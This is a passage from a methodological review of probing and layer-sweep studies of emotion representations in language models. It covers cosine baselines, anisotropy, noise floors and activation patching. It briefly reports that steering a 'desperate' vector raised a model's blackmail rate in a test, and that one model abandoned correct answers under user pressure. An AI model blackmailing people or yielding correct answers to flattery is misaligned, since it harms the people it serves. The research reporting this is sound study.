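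The models were the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt asked for the emotion in the text, and Keeman recorded activations at the colon after "Answer". One set of probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes, and another identified which of the eight emotions a text conveyed. The table gives the highest AUROC across layers.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, without emotion words | Which emotion, with emotion words | Which emotion, without emotion words |
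|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

These results make it very unlikely that the probes were only detecting emotion words. Keeman goes further and concludes that the models have two separate mechanisms, one that detects emotional significance and one that identifies the emotion. That conclusion also relies on interventions, because the probe scores alone fit a single mechanism just as well. Telling a scene of mourning from an ordinary breakfast is easier than telling grief from fear, so one noisy representation of emotion would produce a higher score on the easier task.

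It is also unclear whether the near-perfect probe detects emotion. Keeman checked the vignettes against fixed lists of about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, plus lists of positive and negative words. Most vignettes contained no emotion words from the lists. But other words, such as "urn" and "untouched", could distinguish emotional scenes from neutral ones. Measuring how well such words do this would require a word-count classifier trained on the vignettes themselves.

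Keeman tested whether the probe was responding to vivid writing, using the 1-billion-parameter instruct model and 24 detailed but neutral texts about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. The probe gave the texts an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional and classified none as emotional, which is good evidence that it was not responding to vividness. However, Keeman deliberately left human stakes, relationships, urgency and danger out of these texts, so the probe may be detecting any of those instead of emotion. Detailed scenes of people making an important but unemotional decision would be a better test.

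The scores reached their ceiling within the first 9 to 38% of the layers. Keeman presents this as a sign that the models detect emotional significance early and that the perfect score is not due to overfitting. The held-out scores are evidence against simple overfitting, but a probe that used individual words would also be expected to reach its ceiling early, since early layers are closest to the words.

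The test with detailed neutral texts adds to this doubt. In the 1-billion-parameter instruct model, the probe reached a perfect score at layer 4 of 16, but its average probability for the detailed neutral texts, which was 0.32 at layer 0, did not fall to 0.04 until layer 10. The perfect score at layer 4 does not show that the probe relied on the same information there as at layer 10. The layer-0 activations most likely came from after the first layer, where attention has already brought in information from other words. Keeman describes layer 0 as the token embeddings and its probe as, in effect, a word-count classifier, but the colon has the same embedding in every prompt, so a probe on that embedding could not give different texts different scores.

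Keeman also tested each eight-emotion probe on the other set of texts, which had different writers and a different style. Probes trained on the crowdsourced texts scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, and probes trained on the vignettes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the crowdsourced texts. The probes therefore learned something about the emotions that applies to both sets, but those trained on the crowdsourced texts work less well elsewhere than their near-perfect scores within that set suggest.

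Keeman interprets the higher scores in the second direction as evidence that probes trained without emotion words learn a purer signal. The scores are higher partly because the crowdsourced texts are easier to classify. In the four larger models, transferred probes score 4.6 to 6.6 points lower in one direction, and 4.2 to 5.3 points lower in the other, than probes trained and tested on the same set. By this measure, the two directions differ clearly only in the two smallest models.

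No equivalent test exists for the near-perfect probe, because the crowdsourced set has no neutral texts. The vignettes would allow a different test, in which a researcher could train a probe on two of each emotion's topic areas and test it on the third.

### The bias from choosing the best layer

A researcher who tests a probe at every layer and reports the highest score will usually overstate its accuracy. Suppose a probe performs at chance at all 25 recording points of a 24-layer model. With 100 test texts, its measured accuracy at each point would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 25 scores would average about 60%. Errors in neighbouring layers overlap, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

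The remedy is to choose the layer, λ and any other settings without using the test texts. relm's software selects the layer by cross-validation on the development texts, then scores it on groups it has set aside. According to the guide, someone who keeps revising the analysis after seeing the test results loses this protection. If there are too few texts for a separate test set, a researcher can shuffle the labels many times, record the highest score across all layers for each shuffle, and compare the highest score from the real labels with those.

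When many layers score almost perfectly, picking the best one hardly changes the score, but its position means little. On the texts with emotion words, Keeman's best scores are all at least 0.999, yet the best layers lie anywhere from 52% to 100% of the way through the models, and tiny differences in score could have moved them.

### What a negative result shows

If a probe does no better than guessing, the concept is not linearly readable at that layer and token with those texts and that training procedure. The model may still represent the concept. For example, the researcher may have recorded activations at the last token when the information was at the commas, or set the regularization penalty too high.

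The concept may also take a nonlinear form. In the earlier example, happy success lies at (1, 1), sad failure at (−1, −1), happy failure at (1, −1) and sad success at (−1, 1). Suppose the concept is whether the mood fits the outcome, as it does only in the first two cases. Both the fitting and non-fitting cases average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero. No straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly. The product of the two coordinates is 1 when the mood fits and −1 when it doesn't, so a probe that could multiply them would make no errors.

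Small test sets can also hide a real effect. With 100 independent test texts, a probe whose true accuracy is 55% will score 50% or less nearly one time in five. Braun therefore recommends reporting the smallest effect a study could have detected. One way to estimate it is to add a small known vector to the activations on one side of each pair and increase its length until the probe reliably detects it.

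## Comparing directions between concepts and between models

Once a probe passes these tests, a researcher can compare its direction with the directions for other concepts. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions. If "happy" and "grateful" have a cosine of 0.6, adding one unit of the happy direction to an activation also raises its component along the grateful direction by 0.6. Unrelated directions have cosines near zero. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.03.

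A cosine of 0.6 is therefore far from chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents happiness and gratitude in similar ways. A confound shared by the two sets of texts could also raise the cosine, as could subtracting the same baseline from both. Noise lowers it. In Gemma 2 2B, Henry's split halves agreed at only 0.76, so even two concepts with identical true directions would have scored no higher than that.

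### How the baseline determines the cosine

Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is higher for emotional texts of any kind, the second represents valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), and the third is the same for every text. Happy texts average (1, 0.72, 3), sad ones (1, −0.72, 3) and neutral ones (0, 0, 3). The cosine between "happy" and "sad" depends on what the researcher subtracts from these averages.

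| Baseline subtracted | Happy vector | Sad vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.72, 3) | (1, −0.72, 3) | 0.90 |
| Average of the neutral texts | (1, 0.72, 0) | (1, −0.72, 0) | 0.32 |
| Average of happy, sad and neutral | (0.33, 0.72, 0) | (0.33, −0.72, 0) | −0.65 |
| Average of happy and sad | (0, 0.72, 0) | (0, −0.72, 0) | −1 |

The −1 in the last row results from the subtraction and is not a finding about the model. Subtracting the average of two vectors from each of them leaves half their difference and its exact opposite, so texts about any two topics would give −1.

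The same constraint applies more weakly to larger sets. If k vectors of equal length L have had their average subtracted, they add up to zero. Writing c for their average cosine,

0 = kL² + k(k − 1)L²c, so c = −1/(k − 1)

For 21 emotions this is −0.05, the lowest average cosine possible for any 21 vectors. In the twelve-model study described below, Jeong chose the layer in each model where 21 such vectors had the lowest average cosine. Such vectors reach the minimum if their lengths are equal, so the choice may largely reflect how similar the vectors are in length.

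With a neutral baseline, the cosine can take either sign. Let e be the part that the happy and sad vectors share and v the part that divides them, so that happy is e + v and sad is e − v. If e and v are at right angles, then

cosine = (|e|² − |v|²) / (|e|² + |v|²)

The cosine is negative only if v is longer than e. In the earlier paper on extracting emotion vectors, Jeong subtracted a neutral average and found no negative cosine between opposite emotions in any model. The lowest value for happy and sad was 0.322, in the instruct version of SmolLM2. Jeong scaled the vectors to equal length, which puts e and v at right angles, so the formula applies and gives v a length about 0.72 times that of e.

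Jeong suggested that small models, like children, may represent individual emotions before they organise them by valence, but allowed that a weak valence structure might exist. The positive cosine between happy and sad can't support that suggestion, because it is compatible with a valence component almost three quarters as long as the component the two emotions share. A better test would compare happy–sad with a pair of the same valence, such as happy–blissful, using the same baseline. The mean over all pairs, 0.357, is a poor substitute for the same-valence pair, because nearly half of all pairs also combine a pleasant emotion with an unpleasant one.

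### Six unrelated concepts with a cosine of 0.53

The effect of a shared baseline is just as large in a real model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained linear probes on OLMo-2 1B, a model from the research institute Ai2, for six largely unrelated concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The six directions had a mean cosine of 0.53 when every probe contrasted its concept with the same 40 neutral statements, and 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral texts. The first figure is close to the 0.5 that results from subtracting the same vector from two others, when all three are unrelated and equal in length.

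The study compared directions for six kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Measured against matched neutral texts, the directions had a mean cosine of about 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that they share a component specific to morality. The matched texts rule out a common neutral baseline as the source, but moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component could be emotional charge. The comparison with tense and topic also favors Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion, because the six moral concerns are more closely related to each other than tense is to topic. Six kinds of weather or food would be a stricter control.

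The choice of baseline matters even when the cosine is far from zero. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two moral concerns against each other, such as a nurse who breaks a rule to relieve a patient's pain, and measured how much of each probe direction's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the directions for the two concerns. The average across layers was 9.1%, nearly a hundred times the 0.1% expected for a random direction. But planes formed from two uninvolved concerns contained 3.9%, so the overlap specific to the concerns in the dilemma is much smaller than the comparison with a random direction suggests.

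### Anisotropy

The third number in the example above, which is the same for every text, is a simple case of anisotropy, the tendency of all activations to point in similar directions whatever the text. If every activation has a shared part of length m and an unrelated part of length r, any two activations have a cosine of

m² / (m² + r²)

A few dominant dimensions are enough to give the activations of unrelated texts a high cosine similarity. Suppose 1,023 of an activation's 1,024 numbers vary between texts with a typical size of 1, and the remaining number is always 100. The squares of the varying numbers sum to about 1,023, so the cosine between two texts' activations is about 10,000/11,023, or 0.91, although the activations have only one number in common. Many trained transformers have a few dimensions whose values are far larger than the others for nearly any text.

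Jeong measured anisotropy as the mean cosine similarity between activations for 20 short factual sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France." The last column below comes from the formula.

| Instruct model | Mean cosine between neutral sentences | Length of the shared part relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.686 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.808 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.845 | 2.3 |
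| Gemma-3 1B | 0.988 | 9.1 |

The mean cosines between emotion vectors were 0.441 in Llama 3.2 and 0.357 in SmolLM2, which are 0.245 and 0.451 below the neutral figures. Jeong took these gaps as confirmation that the vectors contain structure specific to emotion.

This comparison is uneven because the neutral figures come from raw activations, which still include the shared part, while the emotion vectors have had a neutral average subtracted. Even if the stories contained no emotion, that subtraction would lower the cosine to around 0.5, as with the unrelated vectors above, so the relevant gaps are closer to 0.06 and 0.14. These gaps are still uncertain, because the 0.5 estimate is based on the assumption that neutral stories vary as much as emotional ones. A researcher could get a proper baseline by dividing neutral stories into 20 groups, treating each group as an emotion, and applying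 the same subtraction.

### Removing the shared part

Subtracting an average removes whatever is constant across the texts, but a dominant number usually varies a little too. Suppose one number averages 1,000 and varies by 1%, while 1,000 others each vary by 0.1. The first varies by 10 and the others together by about 3.2, so the vectors still lie mostly along one line after the subtraction.

A further step is to find the main axes of variation in neutral text and remove them. Van der Ben and colleagues recorded activations for 40 neutral stories and kept enough principal components, p₁ to p_K, to account for half of the variance. They then computed each emotion vector as

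v = u − [(u·p₁)p₁ + … + (u·p_K)p_K]

where u is the average activation for the emotion's stories. This is directional ablation, repeated for each axis. Differences in style or vocabulary that occur in neutral text drop out of the emotion vectors, provided that the 40 stories vary in those respects.

The projection can also remove part of the emotion. In the three-number example, suppose the neutral texts differ mainly in how vivid they are, and vividness raises the first number just as emotion does. Projecting out that axis would change the happy–sad cosine from 0.32 to −1. The model would be unchanged, but the researcher would have lost the part that distinguishes emotional text from neutral text. Cosines are therefore worth reporting both before and after the projection.

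Standard routines for principal components subtract the average first, so the constant part may remain after the projection. This doesn't affect van der Ben and colleagues' search for the main axes among the emotions, because that search subtracts its own average. Anyone computing cosines directly from such vectors would have to subtract the average first.

Subtracting the same vector from both the happy and sad averages doesn't change the straight-line distance between them, although a dominant number can still determine most of that distance.

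Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by subtracting a constant from every cosine in a model's table and dividing by the table's spread, but this did not change the correlation between two models' tables. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the entries, which this operation preserves, and an ordinary correlation already adjusts for differences in average and spread. Any useful correction has to change the vectors before the cosines are computed.

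### Comparing models through tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis compares two models by correlating their lists of pairwise distances between concepts, as Jeong did to compare recording settings within one model. A high correlation means that emotions close together in one model tend to be close together in the other. A researcher cannot directly compare a happiness direction in Qwen with one in Llama using cosine similarity, because the vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, each model has its own arbitrary coordinate system.

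Jeong applied this method to the base and instruct versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong gave every model the same passages for 21 emotions, which yield 210 pairwise distances. Jeong counts the six models as six families, although two are generations of Llama.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ten pairs among five instruct models (Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1) | 0.74 to 0.92, mean 0.83 |
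| Base and instruct versions of each of those five | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Gemma-3 1B instruct and those five | 0.53 to 0.63 |
| Gemma-3 1B base and all eleven others | 0.17 to 0.25 |

The highest correlation between different instruct models was 0.919, between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong interprets this as a family signature that persists despite the difference in size. A more direct explanation may be that Meta trained the smaller model partly to match the outputs of the Llama 3.1 models.

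Instruction training hardly changed the arrangement of emotions in the first five models. But in Gemma-3 1B, the correlation between the base and instruct versions was only 0.19. Jeong proposes that instruction training reorganises emotions only in models whose emotion geometry is still undeveloped, and describes this as a hypothesis because it is based on one model. The comparison also confounds training with depth, since the base vectors come from layer 9 and the instruct vectors from layer 15. Comparing both versions at the same layers would help separate the two effects.

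The cosines for Gemma's base version have a spread of 0.333, the highest of the twelve models, and the spread falls as models get larger. This contradicts the case for calling Gemma undeveloped, in which Jeong describes a low spread as a sign that a model barely distinguishes the emotions and says that Gemma's base version fits this description. A few dominant dimensions would produce a wide spread, because vectors that lie near one line have cosines close to 1 or −1. Jeong acknowledges that numerical error may also contribute, since the model's float16 calculations failed a few layers later.

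Jeong recommends treating comparisons as unreliable if a model's anisotropy exceeds about 0.95. This threshold is a reasonable warning sign, but Gemma's instruct version still reached correlations above 0.5 with an anisotropy of 0.982. Raw anisotropy mainly measures a shared component, which is removed by subtracting the average, so measuring the spread of the emotion vectors after subtraction would be a more direct check.

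Jeong also compared two models that behave differently under repeated pressure from a user. Qwen 2.5 abandoned a correct answer in eight of ten scenarios, and Llama 3.2 did so in two. Their emotion tables still had a correlation of 0.81, and Jeong concludes that the difference in behaviour arises outside the emotion representation. The result shows that two models can arrange emotions similarly and behave differently. But there was little reason to expect a model's tendency to abandon correct answers to affect the distance between "gloomy" and "proud", and the tables don't show how either model uses its emotion directions.

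### How much the passages could explain

Jeong offers three possible reasons for the agreement: the task of predicting text, overlap in the training data, and the way English expresses emotion. A fourth is that all the models process the same passages. If the passages for "gloomy" and "brooding" both describe a rainy evening, every competent model will probably place them close together, whether or not it represents the emotions as similar.

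This explanation is more plausible if each emotion had only one passage. Jeong describes the method as using several passages per emotion, but an appendix gives the total as 21 passages. With one passage each, the table would show distances between 21 texts, and the data could not separate an emotion from the particular scene that conveys it.

A correlation of 0.83 means that most of the variation in the two tables is common to both models. This shared variation could come entirely from the emotions, entirely from the topic, wording and length of the passages, or from any mixture of them. The correlations cannot be used to tell how much comes from the passages.

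Agreement between models may not extend beyond one set of passages. In Jeong's comparison of reading and writing, Mistral's two tables had a correlation of only 0.09. Mistral agreed much better with every other model in the main group on the same passages than it did with itself on different texts. Other settings changed along with the texts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the passages.

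A researcher could write a second set of passages and correlate one model's table for the first set with another model's table for the second. Any remaining agreement could not come from quirks of individual passages. The researcher could also build a table from word counts alone and check how well it predicts the models' tables.

### Valence and arousal

Human ratings provide a standard that does not depend on comparing models. Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence and arousal (intensity). The main point of comparison for small models is *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., Anthropic, 2026), a study of the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

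According to a summary by Van der Ben and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues used stories that conveyed each emotion without naming it. They removed the main components of neutral text, then found the principal components of the emotion vectors and correlated each emotion's position along them with human ratings. The first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. They also steered the model with the vectors. According to Jeong, strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%, while strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it to zero.

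Van der Ben and colleagues found correlations with valence of up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to Claude's. Both peaks came from stories written by Gemma, but stories written by Apertus gave nearly the same results, 0.72 and 0.79. Using two sets of stories guards against the problem with Jeong's passages, because valence was prominent in both models whichever one wrote them.

The evidence for arousal is much weaker. Even with Gemma's stories, which gave the higher correlations, the second component accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in the arousal ratings, compared with 44% in Claude. With Apertus's stories, the correlations peaked at about 0.2. If the 171 emotions were placed randomly on the second component at each of 31 independent layers, the highest correlation would be about 0.18, so this result is weak evidence that the second component represents arousal.

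A model may represent arousal along a third or fourth component even if the correlation is low, because the test only checks whether valence and arousal are the two largest sources of variation among the emotion vectors. This depends partly on the stories. If the stories for different emotions also differ a lot in setting, a component for setting can push arousal out of second place.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in human-written Reddit comments that raters had labelled, and averaged the activations over the tokens. They then trained a logistic probe for each pair of emotions and used its test accuracy as the distance between the two, so emotions that a probe confuses are close. Subtracting a common vector from all the activations does not change how well a linear classifier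 can separate them, so these distances do not depend on the choice of baseline.

Choi and Weber used the distances to draw a two-dimensional map of the emotions at each layer. They rotated and scaled the map to fit human ratings of valence and arousal, then compared the fit with that of 2,000 versions with shuffled emotion labels. The fit was better than chance, at the usual 5% threshold, in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. About two layers in each model would pass by chance. In the much larger Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, 34 of 80 layers passed.

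Choi and Weber built the maps only from comments that the model had classified correctly, so the test favours clear cases. These comments were about 19% of the total for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. Choi and Weber also prompted the models to identify the emotion, so the results do not show that the models arrange emotions this way when processing text for another task.

By one measure of how many axes the distances need, Gemma's 20 emotions required about 17, so the results don't show that two dimensions are enough. The number may be this high partly because accuracy was used as the distance. Gemma's average accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer, which leaves little room for the distances to differ, and 20 points all the same distance apart would need 19 axes.

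The maps have a V shape, with neutral near the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. People's ratings show a similar pattern, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be more arousing than neutral states. This shape could also explain the positive cosines in Jeong's first paper. Relative to neutral, happy and sad lie in opposite directions along the valence axis but in the same direction along the arousal axis. Their cosine is positive whenever the angle between the arms is less than 90 degrees, and a cosine of 0.322 corresponds to 71 degrees. A model could therefore organise emotions by valence, much as people do, and still have a positive cosine between happy and sad.

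## At which layers the concept can be read

All of these comparisons depend on the choice of layer. Jeong took each model's emotion vectors from the layer where the vectors' average cosine was lowest, and van der Ben and colleagues reported the layers where their main axis correlated most strongly with human ratings. A layer sweep, which repeats a measurement at every layer, can show how much this choice matters. The best layer also depends on the measurement, because different measurements of the same activations can peak at different layers.

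### Three curves from one sweep

Researchers usually plot one of three quantities against depth. Held-out accuracy (or AUROC) measures how well a probe trained at a layer classifies new texts. The separation score compares the distance between the average happy and sad activations with the spread within each group. The mean cosine between concepts measures how similar the vectors for happy, sad, afraid and other emotions are, so lower values mean better separation.

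Henry defines the separation score at layer l as

S(l) = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(V⁺ + V⁻))

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the average activations of the happy and sad texts. V⁺ and V⁻ are the variances within each side, summed over all the numbers in the activation. A score of 1 means the two averages are as far apart as a typical text is from the average of its own side.

Because the variance is summed over every number, S can be small even when the concept is easy to read. Suppose an activation has 1,024 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the class means are 4 apart. The total spread is √1,024 = 32, so S is 0.13. But a classifier that used only the direction between the class means would be right 98% of the time. The table adds two later layers, and in the last one, a single number unrelated to happiness has a standard deviation of 100.

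| Layer | Distance between class means | Spread within a class | S | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 32 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Middle | 8 | 32 | 0.25 | over 99.9% |
| Late | 8 | 105 | 0.08 | over 99.9% |

Accuracy barely changes between the early and middle layers, although the distance between the means doubles. S then falls by more than two-thirds in the late layer, even though happiness is as easy to read there as before. Henry acknowledges that two layers with equal scores can differ in how well a classifier could separate the texts. The advantage of S is that it needs no training and has no ceiling.

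The mean cosine between the emotion vectors can give yet another result, because the cosines are high when all the vectors share a large component, even if a probe can easily use the differences between them.

### Why accuracy saturates early

Probe accuracy can approach 100% within a few layers. Many happy texts contain words that sad texts don't, and a probe can use those words as soon as attention has carried information about them to the recorded token. The residual stream tends to keep that information, so accuracy has little room to rise in later layers. Even Keeman's probe for emotional vignettes, which contain few emotion words, reached its peak accuracy early. Harder distinctions take more layers, and Zhao and colleagues' probe for knowledge conflicts peaked only near the middle of Llama3-8B.

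What the probe detects can change after its accuracy has levelled off. When Tigges and colleagues tested negated phrases in GPT-2 small, the score at a word such as "doubt" in "don't doubt" changed sign between the first and tenth of the model's 12 layers. An early score mostly reflects the word itself, while a later one can also reflect the "don't" before it.

An ordinary test set may barely show this change. Suppose 95 of 100 happy texts use plainly positive words and five use phrases such as "couldn't complain". A probe that responds only to individual words could label the first 95 correctly, and one that also handles negation could label all 100, so accuracy would rise by only five points. On a test set of only negated phrases, accuracy would rise from 0 to 100%.

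The curve can also vary more across layers when the direction is tested on a different kind of text. Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment directions from the middle layers transferred best. This fits the results for negation, since a direction that mostly detects particular words is unlikely to work well on texts that use other words.

### The separation score when there is no concept

S is above zero even if the two sets of texts differ only by chance. Suppose a researcher divides 2n unrelated texts at random into two sets of n, and the activations have a total variance of V. The average of n texts has a variance of V/n. The difference between the two averages therefore has a variance of 2V/n and a typical length of √(2V/n). Dividing by the spread within a set, √V, gives

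S ≈ √(2/n)

This is the noise floor. If the true separation is S₀, the measured score is about √(S₀² + 2/n).

| Texts per side | Score with no concept | Score when the true separation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 250 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

A researcher would expect a score of 0.45 from ten meaningless texts per side, but with 250 texts per side the same score is five times the noise floor. Comparing scores from datasets of different sizes is therefore misleading unless the researcher first subtracts 2/n from the square of each score.

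The formula assumes independent texts. If the texts are ten close paraphrases of each of 25 sentences, the floor is closer to √(2/25), or 0.28, than to 0.09. Matched pairs lower the floor, because the noise common to both texts cancels. If the two texts in a pair share half of their variance, the floor for 250 pairs falls to 0.06.

The floor is also less predictable when one number accounts for most of the variance. In that case, with 250 texts per side, S would exceed 0.17 about one time in 20 even with no concept present. Shuffling the labels within pairs and recomputing S at every layer gives the actual range expected by chance for a particular model and dataset.

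### The evidence for middle layers

Jeong measured the mean cosine between 20 emotion vectors at four depths in the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. The last column gives the result of the anisotropy formula from the previous section.

| Depth | Mean cosine | Length of the shared part relative to the emotion's own part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (layer 6) | 0.960 | 4.9 |
| 50% (layer 12) | 0.357 | 0.7 |
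| 75% (layer 18) | 0.407 | 0.8 |
| 100% (layer 24) | 0.930 | 3.6 |

Jeong describes this as a U-shaped curve and suggests that features of individual tokens dominate the early layers and features of the next token dominate the late ones. The sweep does not test that explanation. It also doesn't show that emotions are hard to read at 25% depth, because a probe can distinguish emotions by their differences even when their representations share a part.

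With four points, the lowest value could lie almost anywhere between 25% and 75% of the depth, and layer 18 is nearly as good as layer 12. The last point may also reflect the rescaling that Hugging Face applies to the final entry in its list, since only Hugging Face's numbering has a layer 24 in a 24-layer model. Jeong calls the curve invariant across architectures from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, but shows the sweep only for SmolLM2.

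The later study of twelve models tested every layer. Jeong reports that the best layers were at 25 to 58% of the depth, but the paper's figures for individual models range from about 33 to 58%. The best layer was at about 54% in both versions of Qwen 2.5, 41% in both versions of Mistral, and 38 to 39% in the instruct versions of the two Llama models. In SmolLM2, it was at 54% in the base version and 46% in the instruct version.

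Jeong interprets the best depth as a signature of the model family. The agreement between base and instruct versions is weak support for this, because an instruct model starts from the base model's weights. The agreement between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B is stronger evidence, but it is a single pair of related models. Gemma-3 1B does not fit the pattern, since its best layer is 35% of the way through the model in the base version and 58% in the instruct version. However, numerical failure in the base model's later layers prevented the search from selecting anything deeper than about layer 12 of 26.

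A probe's best layer could also be elsewhere, because the lowest mean cosine may largely reflect how similar the centred vectors are in length.

### Early valence in Gemma, late valence in Apertus

Van der Ben and colleagues found very different curves in two models of similar size. The table gives the correlation between the main axis of the emotion vectors and human ratings of valence, for the stories Gemma wrote.

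| Layer | Apertus-8B (32 layers) | Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 21 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 31 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

In Gemma, the correlation peaks at 38% of the depth and collapses one layer later. In Apertus, it stays near zero for the first half of the model and rises steeply around layer 21. With stories written by Apertus, the correlation in Gemma still falls between layers 16 and 17, and the rise in Apertus comes one or two layers earlier. The difference between the two models therefore does not depend on which model wrote the stories.

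Valence may still be readable in Gemma after layer 16, despite the drop in the curve. The curve tracks only whether valence is the largest source of variation among the emotion vectors. Suppose valence has a variance of 5 at one layer and another property has a variance of 4. If these become 4 and 5 at the next layer, the correlation drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0, although a probe could still read valence almost as well.

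Van der Ben and colleagues have evidence that something like this happened. They compared the arrangement of the emotions at different layers using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. The alignment was at least 0.73 for every pair of layers in Gemma, and it did not drop sharply at the layers where the correlation collapses. In the example with variances of 5 and 4, the alignment between the two layers would be 0.98.

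The flat start in Apertus may have a similar explanation. From layer 2 to layer 8, the correlation for Gemma's stories stays between 0.0894 and 0.0895, and the alignment between these layers is close to 1. This suggests that a component unrelated to valence dominates the emotion vectors and that what each layer adds barely changes it. Valence could already be present in a smaller component. A linear probe trained at each layer to separate pleasant from unpleasant stories would show whether it is, for both models.

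### Negative before positive

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that bad and good news have their strongest effects at different depths. The study used three instruct models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, one from Llama 3.2 and two from Qwen 2.5. Each of 100 neutral prompts had a good-news version and a bad-news version. For example, a prompt about receiving an email from a PhD program had one version about being accepted and another about being rejected.

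The method was activation patching, not probing. Venkatesh ran the neutral prompt, replaced activations at one layer with those from the good-news or bad-news prompt, and measured how the next-token probabilities shifted between words such as "congratulations" and words such as "sorry". The effect was typically largest at 53 to 66% of the model's depth for good news and 14 to 27% for bad news. The difference in depth was statistically significant in all three models.

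The patching results do not show that sadness becomes readable before happiness. Venkatesh suggests that words such as "rejected" may be easy to detect without much context, while good news requires the model to combine more of the sentence. That is possible, but a probe could in principle detect "accepted" in the embeddings just as easily as "rejected".

The layer of the largest effect may instead reflect when information moves between tokens. Replacing the activations at every token would produce essentially the same output at any layer, because later layers compute only from the residual stream. The paper's heat maps show a separate effect for each token position, which suggests that each patch covered one position. A patch at "rejected" works only before attention has copied the information elsewhere, and a patch at the last token works only after it has arrived there.

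The bad-news result has a more basic ambiguity. Venkatesh selects the layer with the "maximum patch effect" but does not specify whether "maximum" means the largest in size or the highest in value. A bad-news patch should lower the score, so its strongest effect is the most negative one. If "maximum" means the highest value, the early layers are where bad news lowered the score least. A layer sweep with two probes, happy against neutral and sad against neutral, would directly test the claim about reading.

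### Allocation zones

Choosing one best layer discards the rest of the curve. Henry instead divides the curve of S into what the paper calls concept allocation zones, in four steps:

1. Compute S at every layer.
2. Find the peaks, ignoring any that rise above their surroundings by less than 0.5% of the highest score.
3. Place a boundary at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks, which Henry calls a saddle, and merge two zones if the valley between them is shallower than 3% of the highest score.
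4. Extend the first zone to the first layer and the last zone to the final layer.

An invented model with eight layers illustrates the procedure.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The peaks are at layers 2 and 6, with a saddle at layer 3. If the saddle is counted in the earlier zone, the two zones cover layers 1 to 3 and layers 4 to 8.

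The zones cover every layer by construction. Even a noise curve would yield at least one zone, so a layer's being inside a zone is not evidence that the model processes the concept there. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, a single zone for causation spans all 48 layers. The informative results are the positions and heights of the peaks.

Across 35 models and seven concepts, Henry found an average of 2.20 zones per concept in each model. Sentiment in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model peaks at layer 10, or 42% of the depth. In the same model, the order of events in time peaks at 17% and 50%. Credibility in GPT-2 XL has a small peak at 19% and its main peak at 94%, where S is 1.17.

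That last result suggests that not every concept is clearest in the middle, but the exact position of the peak is uncertain. In the first version of the paper, the main peak for credibility was at 60%. It moved to 94% after Henry rebuilt the dataset with a full 250 pairs per concept. The same correction lowered the average number of zones from 3.4 to 2.20.

The threshold for a peak, 0.5% of the highest score, is also very low. For credibility in GPT-2 XL it is 0.006, compared with a noise floor of about 0.09. Some small peaks may still be real, because neighbouring layers process the same texts and share much of their sampling error. Henry checked the weakest zones against shuffled data in only five of 28 base models. Resampling the pairs and repeating the segmentation is important because it would show which peaks persist.

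### Whether concepts appear in a fixed order

If models build complex concepts from simpler ones, negation might be clearest at an earlier layer than credibility in every model. Henry predicted that the order of concepts would be consistent across architectures, and tested this on the seven concepts in 29 base models. For each model, Henry used a rank correlation to compare the order of the concepts' main peaks with the average order across models.

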